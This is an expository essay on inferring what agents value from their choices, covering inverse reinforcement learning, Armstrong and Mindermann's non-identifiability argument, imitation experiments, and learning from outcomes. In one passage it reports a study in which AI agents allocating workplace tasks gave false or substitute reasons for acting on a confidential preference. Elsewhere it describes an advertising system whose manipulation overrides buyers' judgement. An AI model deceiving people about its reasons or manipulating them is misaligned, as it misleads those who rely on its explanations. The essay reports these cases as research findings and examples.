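Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between A and B. One candidate reward function gives A 1 unit more reward than B, and the other gives B 1 unit more than A. With β equal to 1, an agent with the first reward function picks A with probability *e*/(*e* + 1), or 73%, and an agent with the second picks A with probability 1/(*e* + 1), or 27%. The likelihood ratio is *e*, about 2.72, so each choice of A multiplies the odds for the first reward function by *e*, and each choice of B divides them by *e*.

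Suppose the observer's values match the first reward function, and the observer can't see the options in the agent's next decision. Copying the agent gains 1 if the agent's values match the observer's and loses 4 if they don't. Not copying gains nothing. If *p* is the probability that the values match, the expected gain from copying is *p* − 4(1 − *p*), or 5*p* − 4, which is positive only if *p* is above 80%.

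| Times the agent has chosen A, and never B | Probability that values match | Expected gain from copying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −1.50 |
| 1 | 73% | −0.34 |
| 2 | 88% | +0.40 |
| 3 | 95% | +0.76 |

An observer who copies after one choice is more likely than not to have found a kindred spirit, and still loses on average. In general, if a match gains *G* and a mismatch loses *L*, copying pays when

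p > L / (G + L)

or equivalently when the odds of a match exceed *L*/*G*. From even odds, that takes more than ln(*L*/*G*) choices of A, where ln is the natural logarithm. A loss of 99 instead of 4 raises the threshold to 99%, but the observer needs only five choices instead of two.

If *L* is smaller than *G*, copying is worthwhile at even odds, and the observer can skip the inference. Copying is also worthwhile from the start when the prior probability of a match is high, as it is among bees that all need the same kind of nest. Defenders of track records are therefore right about cases where values rarely differ or differences do little harm. In other cases, their advice omits the quantity that determines whether copying is worthwhile.

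However, the 95% in the table depends on which candidates the observer considers. Suppose A was on the left each time, and the observer adds a third candidate, that the agent likes whatever is on the left by 1 unit. If all three candidates were equally likely at first, the chance that the agent prefers A itself is only 49% after three choices of A. Two more choices of A with the sides swapped would raise this to 88%. The observer therefore learns more by varying the situation than by repeating it, but must have thought of the third candidate to know what to vary.

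The figures depend just as much on β. If the agent acts on its values half as consistently (β = 0.5), the same three choices give 82% with the original two candidates, barely enough to justify copying. The observer had to assume a value for β, and Armstrong and Mindermann object that an observer cannot check such assumptions about the planner from behaviour alone. Even when the observer knows the planner, several reward functions may fit the behaviour, as with the cat.

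### Whom people copy

People seem to make such inferences without being taught. In the slot-machine experiment by Collette and colleagues, participants watched 100 choices by each player and made 50 of their own, knowing they would have to eat what one of those 50 produced.

How often participants picked the middle of the three machines was the clearest sign of what they were doing. Someone who simply reversed the choices of a player with opposite tastes would swap the ranks of the best and worst machines and leave the middle one's rank unchanged. Instead, participants picked the middle machine less often, and the worst one more often, than when they watched a player with similar tastes. Their use of the middle machine also varied a good deal from person to person, and this was where the inference model most clearly outperformed reversed imitation.

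Participants did somewhat worse overall with the dissimilar player, because they had to translate that player's choices into their own terms. Brain scans gave some further support. While people watched, activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in thinking about other minds, tracked how good the chosen machine was by the player's tastes, even when those tastes were opposed to the observer's. Participants whose activity tracked this more strongly with the dissimilar player also tended to choose better for themselves, with a correlation of 0.39.

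The participants in that experiment had only one player to watch at a time. *Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity* (Taylor-Davies, Droop and Lucas, 2023) tested whom people copy when they have a choice. Its 150 participants collected coloured gems in a simple computer game. Each colour was worth a different number of points, and the values differed between players. Each participant first watched two simulated agents, one of which went for the gems that were valuable to that participant. The game then hid the gems, so participants could see only which way each agent went. Of 72 participants, 63 followed the agent that shared their preferences.

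The next test used gems of new colours, whose value the participants did not know. In two rounds, 50 and then 55 of the 72 participants followed the same agent as before. Similarly, a traveller in an unfamiliar restaurant might copy a friend's order because they usually like the same food. This is reasonable, but it assumes that agreement in one area carries over to another.

In a harder version of the task, a separate group of 78 people saw two new agents choose among gems, and could compare these choices only with those of the original agents. Someone who noticed that a newcomer chose like the agent with familiar tastes could infer that the newcomer was worth following. In the first round 52 people followed it, but in the second only 41 did, about what chance would produce. Some may have wanted to find out what the other gem was worth. When explaining their choices, only 16 of the 78 mentioned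 using the resemblance between agents. Across the whole experiment, 53 people mentioned choosing at random.

These results could also be explained by participants thinking that both agents wanted the same gems and that one was better at getting them. The researchers tried to prevent this by telling participants that the agents were equally capable. An observer in a real clinic isn't told this, so the experiment shows that people can use differences in values when they have already been told how capable the agents are.

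### Using groups to guess at values

Observers often have to decide about someone whose choices they have never seen. They may still know something about the groups that person belongs to. In their 2025 model, Taylor-Davies and colleagues suppose that people belong to hidden groups, that members of a group tend to have similar preferences, and that visible signs such as clothing indicate membership imperfectly. The observer learns from experience what each sign means. The probability that a stranger has certain preferences, given a sign, is then

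P(preferences given sign) = sum over groups of P(preferences given group) × P(group given sign)

Suppose 90% of people with red badges belong to a group in which 80% prefer yellow items, and the rest belong to a group in which 20% do. A stranger with a red badge prefers yellow with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. For an observer who likes yellow and faces the earlier gamble, with a gain of 1 and a loss of 4, this is slightly too low to justify copying the stranger. But if the observer uses it as a prior, one observed choice with a likelihood ratio of *e* would raise the probability to 89%, which is enough.

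The observer in the model doesn't need to know in advance how many groups there are. Each new person probably belongs to one of the larger groups already seen, but may be the first member of a new one.

A simpler theory is that people just copy those who look like them. To tell the two theories apart, Taylor-Davies and colleagues gave 150 new participants a game in which the agents' colours ran from red to blue. Colour sometimes went with preferences that mattered to the participant and sometimes did not. Participants chose between two unfamiliar agents, one from each group, and could guess the agents' tastes only from their colour.

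When the groups differed only in ways that were irrelevant to the participant, people followed both about equally, even if their own avatar had one group's colour. When the groups' preferences did matter, people followed the agent from the group that shared their preferences in 79% of cases when their avatar was grey, and in 69% when its colour was misleading. Looking alike had some influence, but much less than evidence about what the groups liked.

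In another experiment, 60 participants agreed with one group about colour and with the other about shape. Before each choice, they learned which of the two features differed between the hidden items. They tended to follow the first group when colour differed and the second when shape did, at rates between 61% and 76%. Someone who only counted how often they had agreed with each group would have followed the same group throughout.

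These groups had no history, and participants had no loyalties to them. Outside the laboratory, people may trust their own group for reasons other than evidence, and other researchers have found such favouritism even when groups were formed at random. All the agents in these experiments were also equally competent, so participants never had to choose between a skilled stranger and a less skilled friend who shared their tastes.

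### Values in the state of a room

An observer with its own aims copies others to serve those aims, but an assistant's task is to serve someone else's. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes this as a game in which a person and a robot share the person's reward function, but the robot does not know it at first. The robot therefore has no preferences of its own that could conflict with the person's, but it lacks information about what the person wants.

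Instructions supply only part of that information. Someone who sends a robot to a door will probably not tell it to avoid knocking over the vase on the way. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, pointed out that the robot can learn this by looking at the room. If someone has been living there and the vase is intact, they have probably been walking around it.

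The method extends IRL to the case where the observer sees an outcome and none of the actions behind it. For each candidate reward function, the computer considers every history that could have led to the present state, works out how probable each would be for a noisily rational person, and adds up the results:

P(present state given R) = sum, over all histories that end in the present state, of P(history given R)

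Suppose someone who doesn't care about the vase has a 50% chance of breaking it on each walk across the room, while someone who does care never breaks it. After five walks, an intact vase is 32 times as probable if the person cares, so a 50% prior probability that they care rises to about 97%. The intact vase is informative because keeping it whole takes effort. Robohub's *learning preferences by looking at the world* explains that a dusty vase is much weaker evidence that anyone likes dust, because vases get dusty whatever people want.

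Shah and colleagues tested the idea in small grid worlds. Their simulated robot spared the vase and also inferred from two apples in a basket that it should pick more, although nobody had given it a task. In another room, a toy train ran along a track. A robot with a simple penalty for changing anything immediately broke the train to stop it from moving. The robot that reasoned about the past left the train alone, because the train's position could be explained without a person's preferences.

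The method failed when a vase stood far from any route the person would have taken. The unbroken vase was then no evidence of what the person wanted, and the robot walked through it. When the researchers made the robot uncertain about where the person had started, it considered routes past the vase and avoided breaking it. A cystic fibrosis registry has the same limitation. Keeping lungs healthy takes effort, so healthy lungs are good evidence that a clinic values them, but a low rate of resistant infection is poor evidence of caution if the clinic has rarely seen patients at risk.

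The inference also depends on knowing how long the person has been working. Picking two apples in a few minutes suggests that someone wants apples, but taking a hundred times as long suggests that they hardly care. Some of the things people value most, such as oxygen in the air, also don't come from human effort, so a robot that looked only for signs of effort would not learn that they matter.

These demonstrations relied on hand-picked features and a complete description of how each small world worked. In 2021 David Lindner, Shah and colleagues relaxed both requirements in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*. Their program learned the features and worked backwards from a state to the actions likely to have produced it. It could reproduce particular skills of simulated robots from a single snapshot.

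Developers of language models mostly ask people directly which of two answers is better. They fit a reward function to the replies, usually with the same exponential rule, which gives a 73% chance of choosing an answer worth 1 unit more than the other. They then train the model to produce answers that score well. This avoids reconstructing anyone's past, but it still assumes that people make fewer mistakes as the difference in value grows. When someone prefers a flattering answer to an accurate one, the developer must decide whether that person values flattery or has made a mistake.

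## The view that behaviour alone cannot settle what an agent values

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that an agent's behaviour alone cannot settle what it values, even for an observer who knows exactly what the agent would do in every possible situation. When someone chooses a flattering answer over an accurate one, for example, just watching them for longer cannot settle whether they value flattery or made a mistake.

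For any policy π and any reward function *R*, however absurd, some planner turns *R* into π, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always returns π. So an observer who knows nothing about the planner cannot rule out any reward function by watching behaviour.

Many reward functions also fitted the behaviour of the cat that always went to the kitchen, but that ambiguity is milder. An observer can learn everything that matters about a perfectly rational agent's rewards by watching it in enough different environments. More environments do not help here, because the agent may be making mistakes in all of them.

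### Three explanations of one prescription

Suppose a cystic fibrosis patient has been coughing for four days. The team can prescribe antibiotics or wait, and it always prescribes them. Each row of this table fits that policy perfectly.

| Planner | Reward for prescribing | Reward for waiting | Why the team prescribes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | It prescribes whatever the rewards are |
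| Greedy | 1 | 0 | It takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | It takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

On the first explanation the team wants nothing, on the second it wants exactly what it does, and on the third it always does what it likes least. Armstrong and Mindermann call such pairs degenerate. The same method works for a policy covering millions of situations, by assigning 1 to whatever the agent does in each of them and 0 to everything else, or by reversing the signs.

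An observer can also reverse the signs of a sensible explanation. For any planner *p*, let −*p* be the planner that treats each reward function as *p* would treat its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R)

because the two minus signs cancel. Perhaps the team wants healthy lungs and is fairly good at protecting them. The same prescriptions fit a team that wants to damage lungs and is so bad at it that it protects them instead.

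### Why simplicity does not help

Nobody would take these degenerate explanations seriously, but preferring the simplest explanation that fits does not rule them out, because they are very simple.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. If a planner and reward function fit the behaviour, applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy, so the pair cannot be much shorter than the policy itself. A program that already contains the policy needs only a few more lines to write out one of the degenerate pairs, such as "ignore the rewards and do this". The three degenerate pairs are therefore about as short as an explanation can be.

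A believable explanation of a person's behaviour is probably longer than the simplest one that fits it. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. An explanation that treats this as a bias has to specify how strong the bias is, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It also has to distinguish bias from preference, and people draw that line in different places. When psychologists asked about a famous puzzle about gambles, people disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

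Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that it is a conjecture that believable explanations are longer. They cannot prove it without a definition of "believable", and such a definition would already solve most of the problem. The sign reversal doesn't depend on this conjecture. Putting a minus sign in front of a planner and a reward function adds almost nothing to the length of the program, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

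Program length also depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language that shortens the believable explanation to a single symbol, but they would first have to know which explanation that is. Counting running time as well as program length does not exclude the degenerate pairs either. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex excludes the three in the table, but it leaves mixtures of them, such as a planner that is indifferent in some situations and greedy in the rest.

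### Predicting an agent and serving it

Despite the theorem, an observer who already knows the policy can predict what the agent will do. Every pair that fits the policy yields the same prescriptions, so a rival clinic can copy the team's practice without knowing which pair is correct.

This ambiguity becomes a problem when someone wants to improve on the agent or serve its values. A consultant who accepted the greedy explanation would conclude that the team's decisions were already perfect. One who accepted the indifferent explanation would conclude that no change could make things better or worse, and one who accepted the reversed explanation would advise the team to stop prescribing.

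Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show how bad this could be. Suppose an assistant wants to serve an agent whose rewards could be anything between −1 and 1. Whatever policy π the assistant follows,

largest regret of π by any R ≥ ½ × largest regret of any policy by any R

This again follows from reversing the reward function. The regret of π under *R* and its regret under −*R* always add up to the difference between the best and worst totals achievable under *R*, so at least one of the two regrets must be half that difference or more.

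In the clinic, prescribing might be worth 1 and waiting −1, or the other way round. An assistant that always recommends prescribing risks a regret of 2, the largest possible. Tossing a coin reduces the worst-case regret to 1, and no policy has a lower worst case. This bound is for an assistant that can rule nothing out, and one with reason to think that clinics usually want healthy lungs can expect to do far better.

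Online advertising shows how choosing the wrong explanation for behaviour could do harm. If a system shows someone a manipulative advertisement and they buy the product, they may be a rational buyer who likes it, or they may have other preferences and the advertisement has overridden their judgement. A system that assumes buyers are rational will infer that the person wanted the product, and that its manipulation served them well.

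Evidence from inside the agent might help show what it values. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting with great confidence, and she calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his manner that he has the better hand. The two aims are opposites here, yet they lead to the same action. If Alice were a computer program, a programmer could check whether the program estimated its chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. The programmer would still have to know that a variable labelled "chance of winning" represented that.

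In practice, people would find out what Alice wants by watching her when she already knows Bob's cards. That works because they assume she is trying to get what she wants.

### The last apple

In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), the economist Amartya Sen argued that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. His argument challenges an assumption of revealed preference theory that comes before any question about planners.

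*External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) quotes the best-known example. A dinner guest can take the last apple in the basket or go without, and politely goes without. If the basket had held two apples, the same guest would have taken one. Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference counts this as inconsistent, because the guest chooses nothing over an apple in the first case and reverses that choice in the second. Anyone who knows about table manners can see that the guest likes apples but doesn't want to take the last one.

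A menu can also give the chooser information. In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would stay at home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine, because the offer of cocaine changes their opinion of the acquaintance.

Bossert and Suzumura reply that economists can keep their theory if they add the norms to it. They list each option that the norms forbid, together with the menu on which it is forbidden, such as taking an apple when it is the only one. A ranking then explains a person's choices if the person always picks the highest-ranked option that the norms permit. The guest's behaviour fits a ranking that puts apples above nothing, because refusing the last apple no longer counts as evidence of dislike.

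But the observer has to learn the norms from somewhere other than the choices, and almost any list of norms is compatible with the theory. An observer could claim that, on every menu, the norms forbid every option except the one the person chose. Any behaviour would then fit any ranking, just as any behaviour fits any reward function if the planner is indifferent.

Another reply, which also removes the inconsistency, is to describe the options more fully, so that "the last apple" and "one of two apples" are different options. But an observer who may redescribe options without limit can make any choices consistent, and then can't infer anything about what the agent would choose from one menu from its choices on another. To avoid this, the observer has to decide which differences between menus matter to the agent.

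Norms can also lead agents to hide a preference that they still act on. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) simulated a company where AI agents divided up tasks on behalf of employees. Two employees had said in private messages that they wanted to avoid a colleague who had harassed people. When the agents had no instructions about confidentiality, 71% disclosed this preference, but under strong instructions only 1% did. Of the 135 agents that acted on the preference in the main experiment, 107 gave a false or substitute reason, for example that their employee was better suited to another task. A colleague who saw only the public discussion could easily conclude that the employee just liked the other task.

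### Behaviour without a reward function

Sen's dinner guest still has preferences, even if manners sometimes override them. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that a theory of human behaviour needs no underlying reward function. In their theory, people act by completing patterns they have learned from their culture, much as a language model continues a text. In effect, they work out what kind of situation they are in, what kind of person they are, and what a person like them does in a situation like this.

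In their example, Alice sees an apple and a banana, and remembers that she is hungry and likes apples. The most likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that a friend asked her to save the apple for him, the likely continuation is that she eats the banana. The model never assigns a value to each fruit and chooses the higher one.

People can still weigh consequences and choose the best option, but on this theory they do so because they have learned to see it as the proper way to decide in certain settings, such as economics or management. Much expertise may work differently. Hadza bow makers in Tanzania produce effective hunting bows, yet a study found that experts were unaware of some of the design's trade-offs. Most participants explained their choices with remarks such as "it is the Hadza way".

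Leibo and colleagues also object that revealed preference and IRL assume a fixed reward function. Someone who used to choose rock music and now chooses electronic music violates that assumption, though they may just have changed their mind. This is a good objection to methods that pool years of behaviour. It is weaker against IRL in general, because a researcher can let the rewards depend on a person's age or past experience, although the researcher then has more to infer.

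The researchers accept that incentives affect people, but claim that pattern completion can explain everything that rewards explain, with fewer assumptions. Whether it needs fewer assumptions is debatable, because the theory's one mechanism contains a whole culture's worth of learned patterns. In the fruit example, "Alice likes to eat apples" plays much the same role as a reward. If the two theories explain the same behaviour equally well, behaviour cannot show which is right. An observer who believed the pattern-completion theory would still have to infer something hidden, namely what kind of person Alice takes herself to be and which norms she has absorbed.

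### Charity

People nevertheless judge each other's aims and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not get from observation. Philosophers had already tried to describe what such assumptions might be.

In his 1973 paper "Radical Interpretation", Donald Davidson considered someone trying to understand a speaker of an unknown language. Whether the speaker accepts a sentence depends both on what it means and on what the speaker believes, and the interpreter knows neither. Davidson's solution was to assume that the speaker is mostly right, which philosophers call the principle of charity. If people say "Es regnet" when it is raining nearby, the interpreter should take the sentence to mean that it is raining, rather than give it a strange meaning and assume the speakers hold an equally strange belief.

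In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), David Lewis extended the principle of charity to desires. He argued that an interpreter should attribute the beliefs and desires that would be reasonable for someone with the agent's history and evidence, and that these should give the agent good reasons for what it does. The attributed beliefs can still be false, since a reasonable person with misleading evidence will believe false things.

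Charity excludes all the degenerate explanations of the clinic. A team that prescribes regardless of the rewards has no reasons for what it does. The greedy explanation requires the team to want prescriptions for their own sake, and the reversed one requires it to want what it always avoids. But charity doesn't settle the original question of whether the team accepts the risk of resistance for the sake of a patient's lungs or underestimates that risk after seeing few resistant infections, because both are reasonable.

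Charity adds the assumption that the agent resembles its interpreter, or at least meets the interpreter's standards of good sense. Those standards vary, and in a 1984 study Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, so two charitable interpreters might attribute different values to one person. A charitable interpreter will also tend to mistake strange or malicious values for more familiar ones, which could be dangerous for someone deciding whether to trust the agent.

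### Goals that help to predict

Daniel Dennett defended a more practical approach, most fully in his 1987 book *The Intentional Stance*. One could predict a chess computer's moves by studying its circuits or its program, but it is far easier to assume that it wants to win and will choose a good move. Dennett held that if treating something as a rational agent with beliefs and desires reliably predicts a wide range of its behaviour, then it really has beliefs and desires in the only sense that matters. He accepted that two different sets of beliefs and desires might predict an agent's behaviour equally well, and that there might then be no further fact about which set was correct.

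This reply is strongest when the observer knows only part of the policy, a case Armstrong and Mindermann set aside by assuming that the observer knows all of it. Someone who has watched a chess computer play ten games knows very little of its policy. They can use "it wants to win" to predict its moves in new positions, but a degenerate explanation gives them no predictions until they fill in what the computer would do there. So an observer who needs predictions has a good reason to attribute ordinary goals.

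Prediction cannot rule out the sign reversal, however. A computer that wants to lose but always picks the worst move for that purpose will play exactly the same moves as one that wants to win and always picks the best move, in new positions as well as old. Dennett avoids this problem by assuming from the start that the agent is rational. That assumption is harmless for someone who only wants to beat the computer, but someone who wants to help it get what it wants depends on it completely.

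Dennett's assumption also causes problems with agents that regularly make mistakes. Suppose a person smokes every day but wishes they could stop. Assuming that they want to smoke will usually predict their behaviour correctly, but a friend who bought them cigarettes on that assumption would not be helping them.

### Building in particular mistakes

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, tried to deal with such cases by specifying which mistakes the observer should look for. They extended IRL to agents that may have false beliefs or overvalue immediate rewards. Their model uses hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward *d* steps away by 1 + *kd*, where *k* measures impatience. Discounting this way can make people abandon their own plans.

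Suppose someone assigns a value of 10 to a meal at a vegetarian café and 6 to a doughnut, with *k* equal to 1. At the start of a walk, the doughnut shop is four steps away and the café is six. The café is worth 10/7, or 1.43, and the doughnut 6/5, or 1.2, so the walker sets off for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth its full 6 and the café, two steps away, is worth only 10/3, so the walker goes in. A "naive" agent does not foresee this reversal, while a "sophisticated" one takes a longer route to avoid the temptation.

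A program by Evans and colleagues applies Bayes' rule to many combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience and random error. In one test, the agent ate twice at a doughnut shop and once at a café, after taking the longer route. A model without impatience inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts and that the café visit was a random error. Evans and colleagues' program gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the café, because a detour makes sense for someone avoiding temptation.

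Fifty people who saw the same three trips were about as divided, with 54% (±7 percentage points) thinking that the agent preferred the café. The researchers treat this agreement as support for their model, but it shows only that the program can reproduce human judgement, including its uncertainty. The judgement could still be wrong, since a simulated walker's route fits several sets of preferences.

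False beliefs add more possible explanations for an agent's behaviour. An agent that takes a longer route may be heading for a noodle shop along it, unaware that the shop is closed. When the researchers asked people to explain such routes in their own words, people cited false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation.

The method replaces a general assumption of rationality with a list of possible mistakes and a prior probability for each. The 59% rises if the observer gives random error a lower prior probability. If the agent's real mistake is not on the list, the program will attribute its effects to a mistake that is on the list, or possibly to a preference.

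Recent work in economics shows how much can remain open even with a definite model of how people fall short of rationality. Akgün and Gerasimou (2026), in *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice*, start with someone who picks *x* over *y*, *y* over *z* and *z* over *x*, and who picks *x* when all three are available. No single ranking fits these choices if the person always takes the best option. They considered three models:

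- In the shortlisting model, the person eliminates some options by one criterion and then chooses among the rest by another. Twelve pairs of criteria fit the choices.
- In the limited-attention model, the person has a fixed ranking but overlooks some options, and removing an overlooked option doesn't change what they notice. Eleven combinations of ranking and attention fit.
- In the overwhelming-choice model, the person also has a fixed ranking, but may overlook options in a large menu that they would notice in a smaller one. Six combinations fit.

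The two attention models together allow five of the six possible rankings of *x*, *y* and *z*. The person may like *x* best and have overlooked it when they chose *z*, or may like *x* least and have chosen it from the full menu because they noticed nothing else.

Akgün and Gerasimou then applied the models to real choices among knitting patterns. In an experiment with four dresses, a single ranking fitted the choices of 195 of 277 people. The limited-attention model perfectly fitted 75 of the other 82, but with an average of 1,932 different explanations per person. They reduced this average to about eight by discarding any explanation in which the person could have noticed more options and still made the same choices with the same ranking. This is charitable because it favours explanations closer to full rationality.

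In a second experiment, with five ponchos, the limited-attention model fitted all 167 people whose choices no single ranking could explain. It also fitted all 10,000 randomly generated sets of choices, so the perfect fit was no evidence that the model was right. Treating people as rational choosers who had made a few mistakes, usually one or two, left an average of only about 1.5 possible rankings per person in each experiment. That narrower result depends on counting the choices that don't fit a ranking as mistakes. The attention models assume instead that people made those choices by applying their true ranking to the options they noticed.

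## Whether a good outcome shows a good choice

The researchers who studied knitting patterns could at least see what each person chose, but an observer who sees only results has to guess the choice too. Defenders of track records treat a good result as evidence of a good choice. This is the first point on which the three views disagree. Whether the defenders are right depends on what the choice required giving up and on how luck affects results.

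### Half a teaspoon of fertiliser

Maize farmers in western Kenya get their biggest harvests with one teaspoon of fertiliser per plant, which is also the amount the government recommends. Farmers who use that much would raise their net income by about a quarter if they halved the dose, but surprisingly, they haven't learned this from each other. Wolitzky (2018) suggests in *Learning from Others’ Outcomes* that this is because farmers can see a neighbour's harvest more easily than the fertiliser that went into it.

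In Wolitzky's model, farmers arrive over time, and each chooses once between a full dose and a half dose. Before choosing, a farmer sees the harvests of a random sample of earlier farmers, but not their doses or profits. In the worked example, a crop fails 10% of the time with a full dose. With a half dose, it fails 20% of the time if the local soil suits half doses and 30% of the time if it doesn't. Nobody knows which soil the village has. The half dose saves enough money to justify a 20% failure rate but not a 30% one, and farmers initially think it is the better bet.

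Let *x*₁ be the share of farmers who use half doses if the soil is suitable, and *x*₀ the share who do so if it is unsuitable. The failure rates across the village are then

suitable soil: 0.1(1 − x₁) + 0.2x₁ = 0.1 + 0.1x₁

unsuitable soil: 0.1(1 − x₀) + 0.3x₀ = 0.1 + 0.2x₀

The two rates are equal when *x*₁ = 2*x*₀. A failed crop is then equally likely on either soil, so it carries no information about which soil the village has.

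The village tends to drift towards that point. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose everyone uses half doses if the soil is suitable, so 20% of crops fail. The table's last column gives the likelihood ratio of one failed crop for suitable against unsuitable soil.

| Share using half doses if soil is unsuitable | Failures on unsuitable soil | Failures on suitable soil | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
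| 100% | 30% | 20% | 0.67 |
| 75% | 25% | 20% | 0.80 |
| 60% | 22% | 20% | 0.91 |
| 50% | 20% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 0% | 10% | 20% | 2.00 |

The village starts in the top row, where a failed crop is evidence that the soil is unsuitable. Farmers who see many failures go back to full doses. But as they do, harvests on unsuitable soil improve, and each failure becomes weaker evidence. At 50%, harvests carry no information about the soil, so newcomers rely only on their initial opinion. They use half doses, which pushes the share of half doses back up. Everyone makes the right choice in the bottom row, but the village can't get there without passing through 50%.

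Seeing more harvests doesn't solve this. A farmer who looks at a thousand harvests instead of ten can detect a smaller difference in failure rates, so the village moves closer to the 50% row. But Wolitzky proves that, as samples grow and time passes, the village settles near the line *x*₁ = 2*x*₀ and never crosses it. Even at the best point on that line, half the farmers on unsuitable soil use too little fertiliser. Watching the neighbours therefore removes at most half of the expected loss from ignoring them.

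More generally, let *q* be the success rate of the old method and *g* the success rate of the new one when it is worth adopting. If everyone chooses correctly, the success rate is *g* when the new method is worth adopting and *q* when it isn't. With large samples and enough time, learning from outcomes alone therefore

succeeds if g > q, and fails if g < q

A high-yield variety of maize meets the condition for success, because farmers who rightly adopt it get visibly better harvests. Half doses don't meet it, because farmers who rightly adopt them get slightly worse harvests, and nobody else can see the money they save.

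The failure result assumes that the earliest farmers know little about the soil and that only two kinds of soil are possible. With three or more kinds, farmers can sometimes learn the truth, but they may have to draw strange conclusions on the way, for example by using half doses after seeing few or many good harvests but not after seeing a middling number.

The losses also shrink when outcomes are very clear. Suppose parents are deciding whether to skip a perfectly effective vaccine against a disease that has either vanished or infects every unvaccinated child. If the disease is still around, about 25% of parents will wrongly skip the vaccine when each looks at five other children, and about 6% will when each looks at 50. More observations help in this case, though 50 is a lot of children to ask about.

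American medicine offers some loose support for the theory. A review of 2,128 cost-effectiveness estimates from 887 medical studies found that 72% were for innovations that raised both quality and cost, while 1.6% were for innovations that lowered both. Some of the neglected savings look very large. When a less invasive procedure replaces bypass surgery for one kind of heart disease, the patient loses the equivalent of 13 hours of healthy life, but the change saves $4,944, or more than $3 million for each year of healthy life lost. Wolitzky acknowledges many other possible explanations for the shortage of such innovations. For example, doctors and patients may simply dislike accepting worse health to save money.

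### Costs the observer cannot see

An agent may get excellent results because it is skilful, or because it pays more for them than the observer would. Suppose a good harvest is worth £100, a full dose costs £30 and a half dose costs £15. On suitable soil, a farmer using full doses makes £90 − £30 = £60 on average, and one using half doses makes £80 − £15 = £65. An observer who ranks the two by their harvests will copy the farmer using full doses, who makes £5 less on average.

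Schlag's copiers avoid this mistake because they see both the action and its full payoff. When actions are visible, a newcomer can also copy a random earlier person and do as well as the average, so the average payoff never falls. Wolitzky shows that the average payoff can fall when people see only outcomes.

Some outcomes reveal the action that caused them. If a village has only ever grown maize, a pineapple in a neighbour's field shows what the neighbour planted. But a bigger maize harvest could come from a new variety, more fertiliser or good weather.

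Hidden costs are less of a problem for someone who only wants the result. A miller who buys maize can rely on a farmer who overspends on fertiliser, because the farmer pays for it. The miller should worry only if the farmer is likely to go bankrupt. So those who defend trusting agents on their track records can accept Wolitzky's result, provided the cost doesn't fall on the person relying on the agent or on anyone that person cares about.

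In cystic fibrosis care, it may well fall on such a person. Suppose a clinic held back antibiotics to limit resistance, and its patients had slightly worse lung function this year but fewer untreatable infections ten years later. In Wolitzky's terms, this restraint is like the half dose because it makes the visible result worse but saves a cost that the ranking leaves out. A ranking by lung function would place this clinic below one that had used up its patients' future treatment options, even if every family would have preferred the restraint. Someone who believes an observer must infer values first can point to this case. But resistance can also be measured, and adding it to the registry would help families without anyone having to work out what the staff valued.

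### Why the best results may not come from the ablest

Even when every choice costs the same, luck can keep results from matching ability. In the familiar weak version of this point, the best performer is probably not the most able person. *Why the tails come apart* explains that the people who are most extreme on one measure are seldom the most extreme on another, even when the two are closely related. But the best performers may still be more able on average than everyone below them, in which case copying them is sensible.

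The management researchers Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu made the stronger claim in 2012 that the very best performers can be less able, on average, than the next best. In *A normative theory of luck*, Liu and Tsay (2023) trace this idea to earlier work by James March and describe two ways the pattern can arise, through risk-taking and luck that reinforces itself.

In March's 1991 model, firms draw their results from normal distributions with different averages and spreads, and the spread matters more for who comes first as the number of competitors grows. Suppose cautious firms average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, while bold firms average 0 with a standard deviation of 3. When one firm of each kind competes, the cautious firm wins 62% of the time. With 50 of each, the best cautious firm typically scores about 3.2 and the best bold one about 6.7, and a bold firm comes first more than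 99% of the time. An observer who copies the winner of the larger contest will therefore usually copy the strategy with the lower average.

In Denrell and Liu's model, results depend on ability and on how strongly early success increases later success. Agents differ more in the strength of this effect than in ability. Denrell explains on his website that extreme performance therefore indicates strong rich-get-richer effects rather than exceptional skill.

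In a simplified version, suppose half of all singers are able, and each of their songs has a 60% chance of becoming a hit. Songs by the rest have a 40% chance. Each singer releases ten songs. For half the singers in each group, the songs succeed or fail independently. For the others, all ten songs have the same outcome as the first, because only a hit brings lasting publicity.

| Hits out of ten | Share of singers who are able |
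|---|---|
| 5 | 50% |
| 6 | 69% |
| 7 | 84% |
| 8 | 92% |
| 9 | 96% |
| 10 | 60% |

Singers with nine hits out of ten must have had independent songs, so each hit is separate evidence of ability. More than 99% of those with ten hits had one success, lucky or deserved, that led to the other nine. Their perfect record is no stronger evidence of ability than a single hit, with a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4. If every singer's songs had been independent, ten hits would have raised the probability that a singer had ability to 98%.

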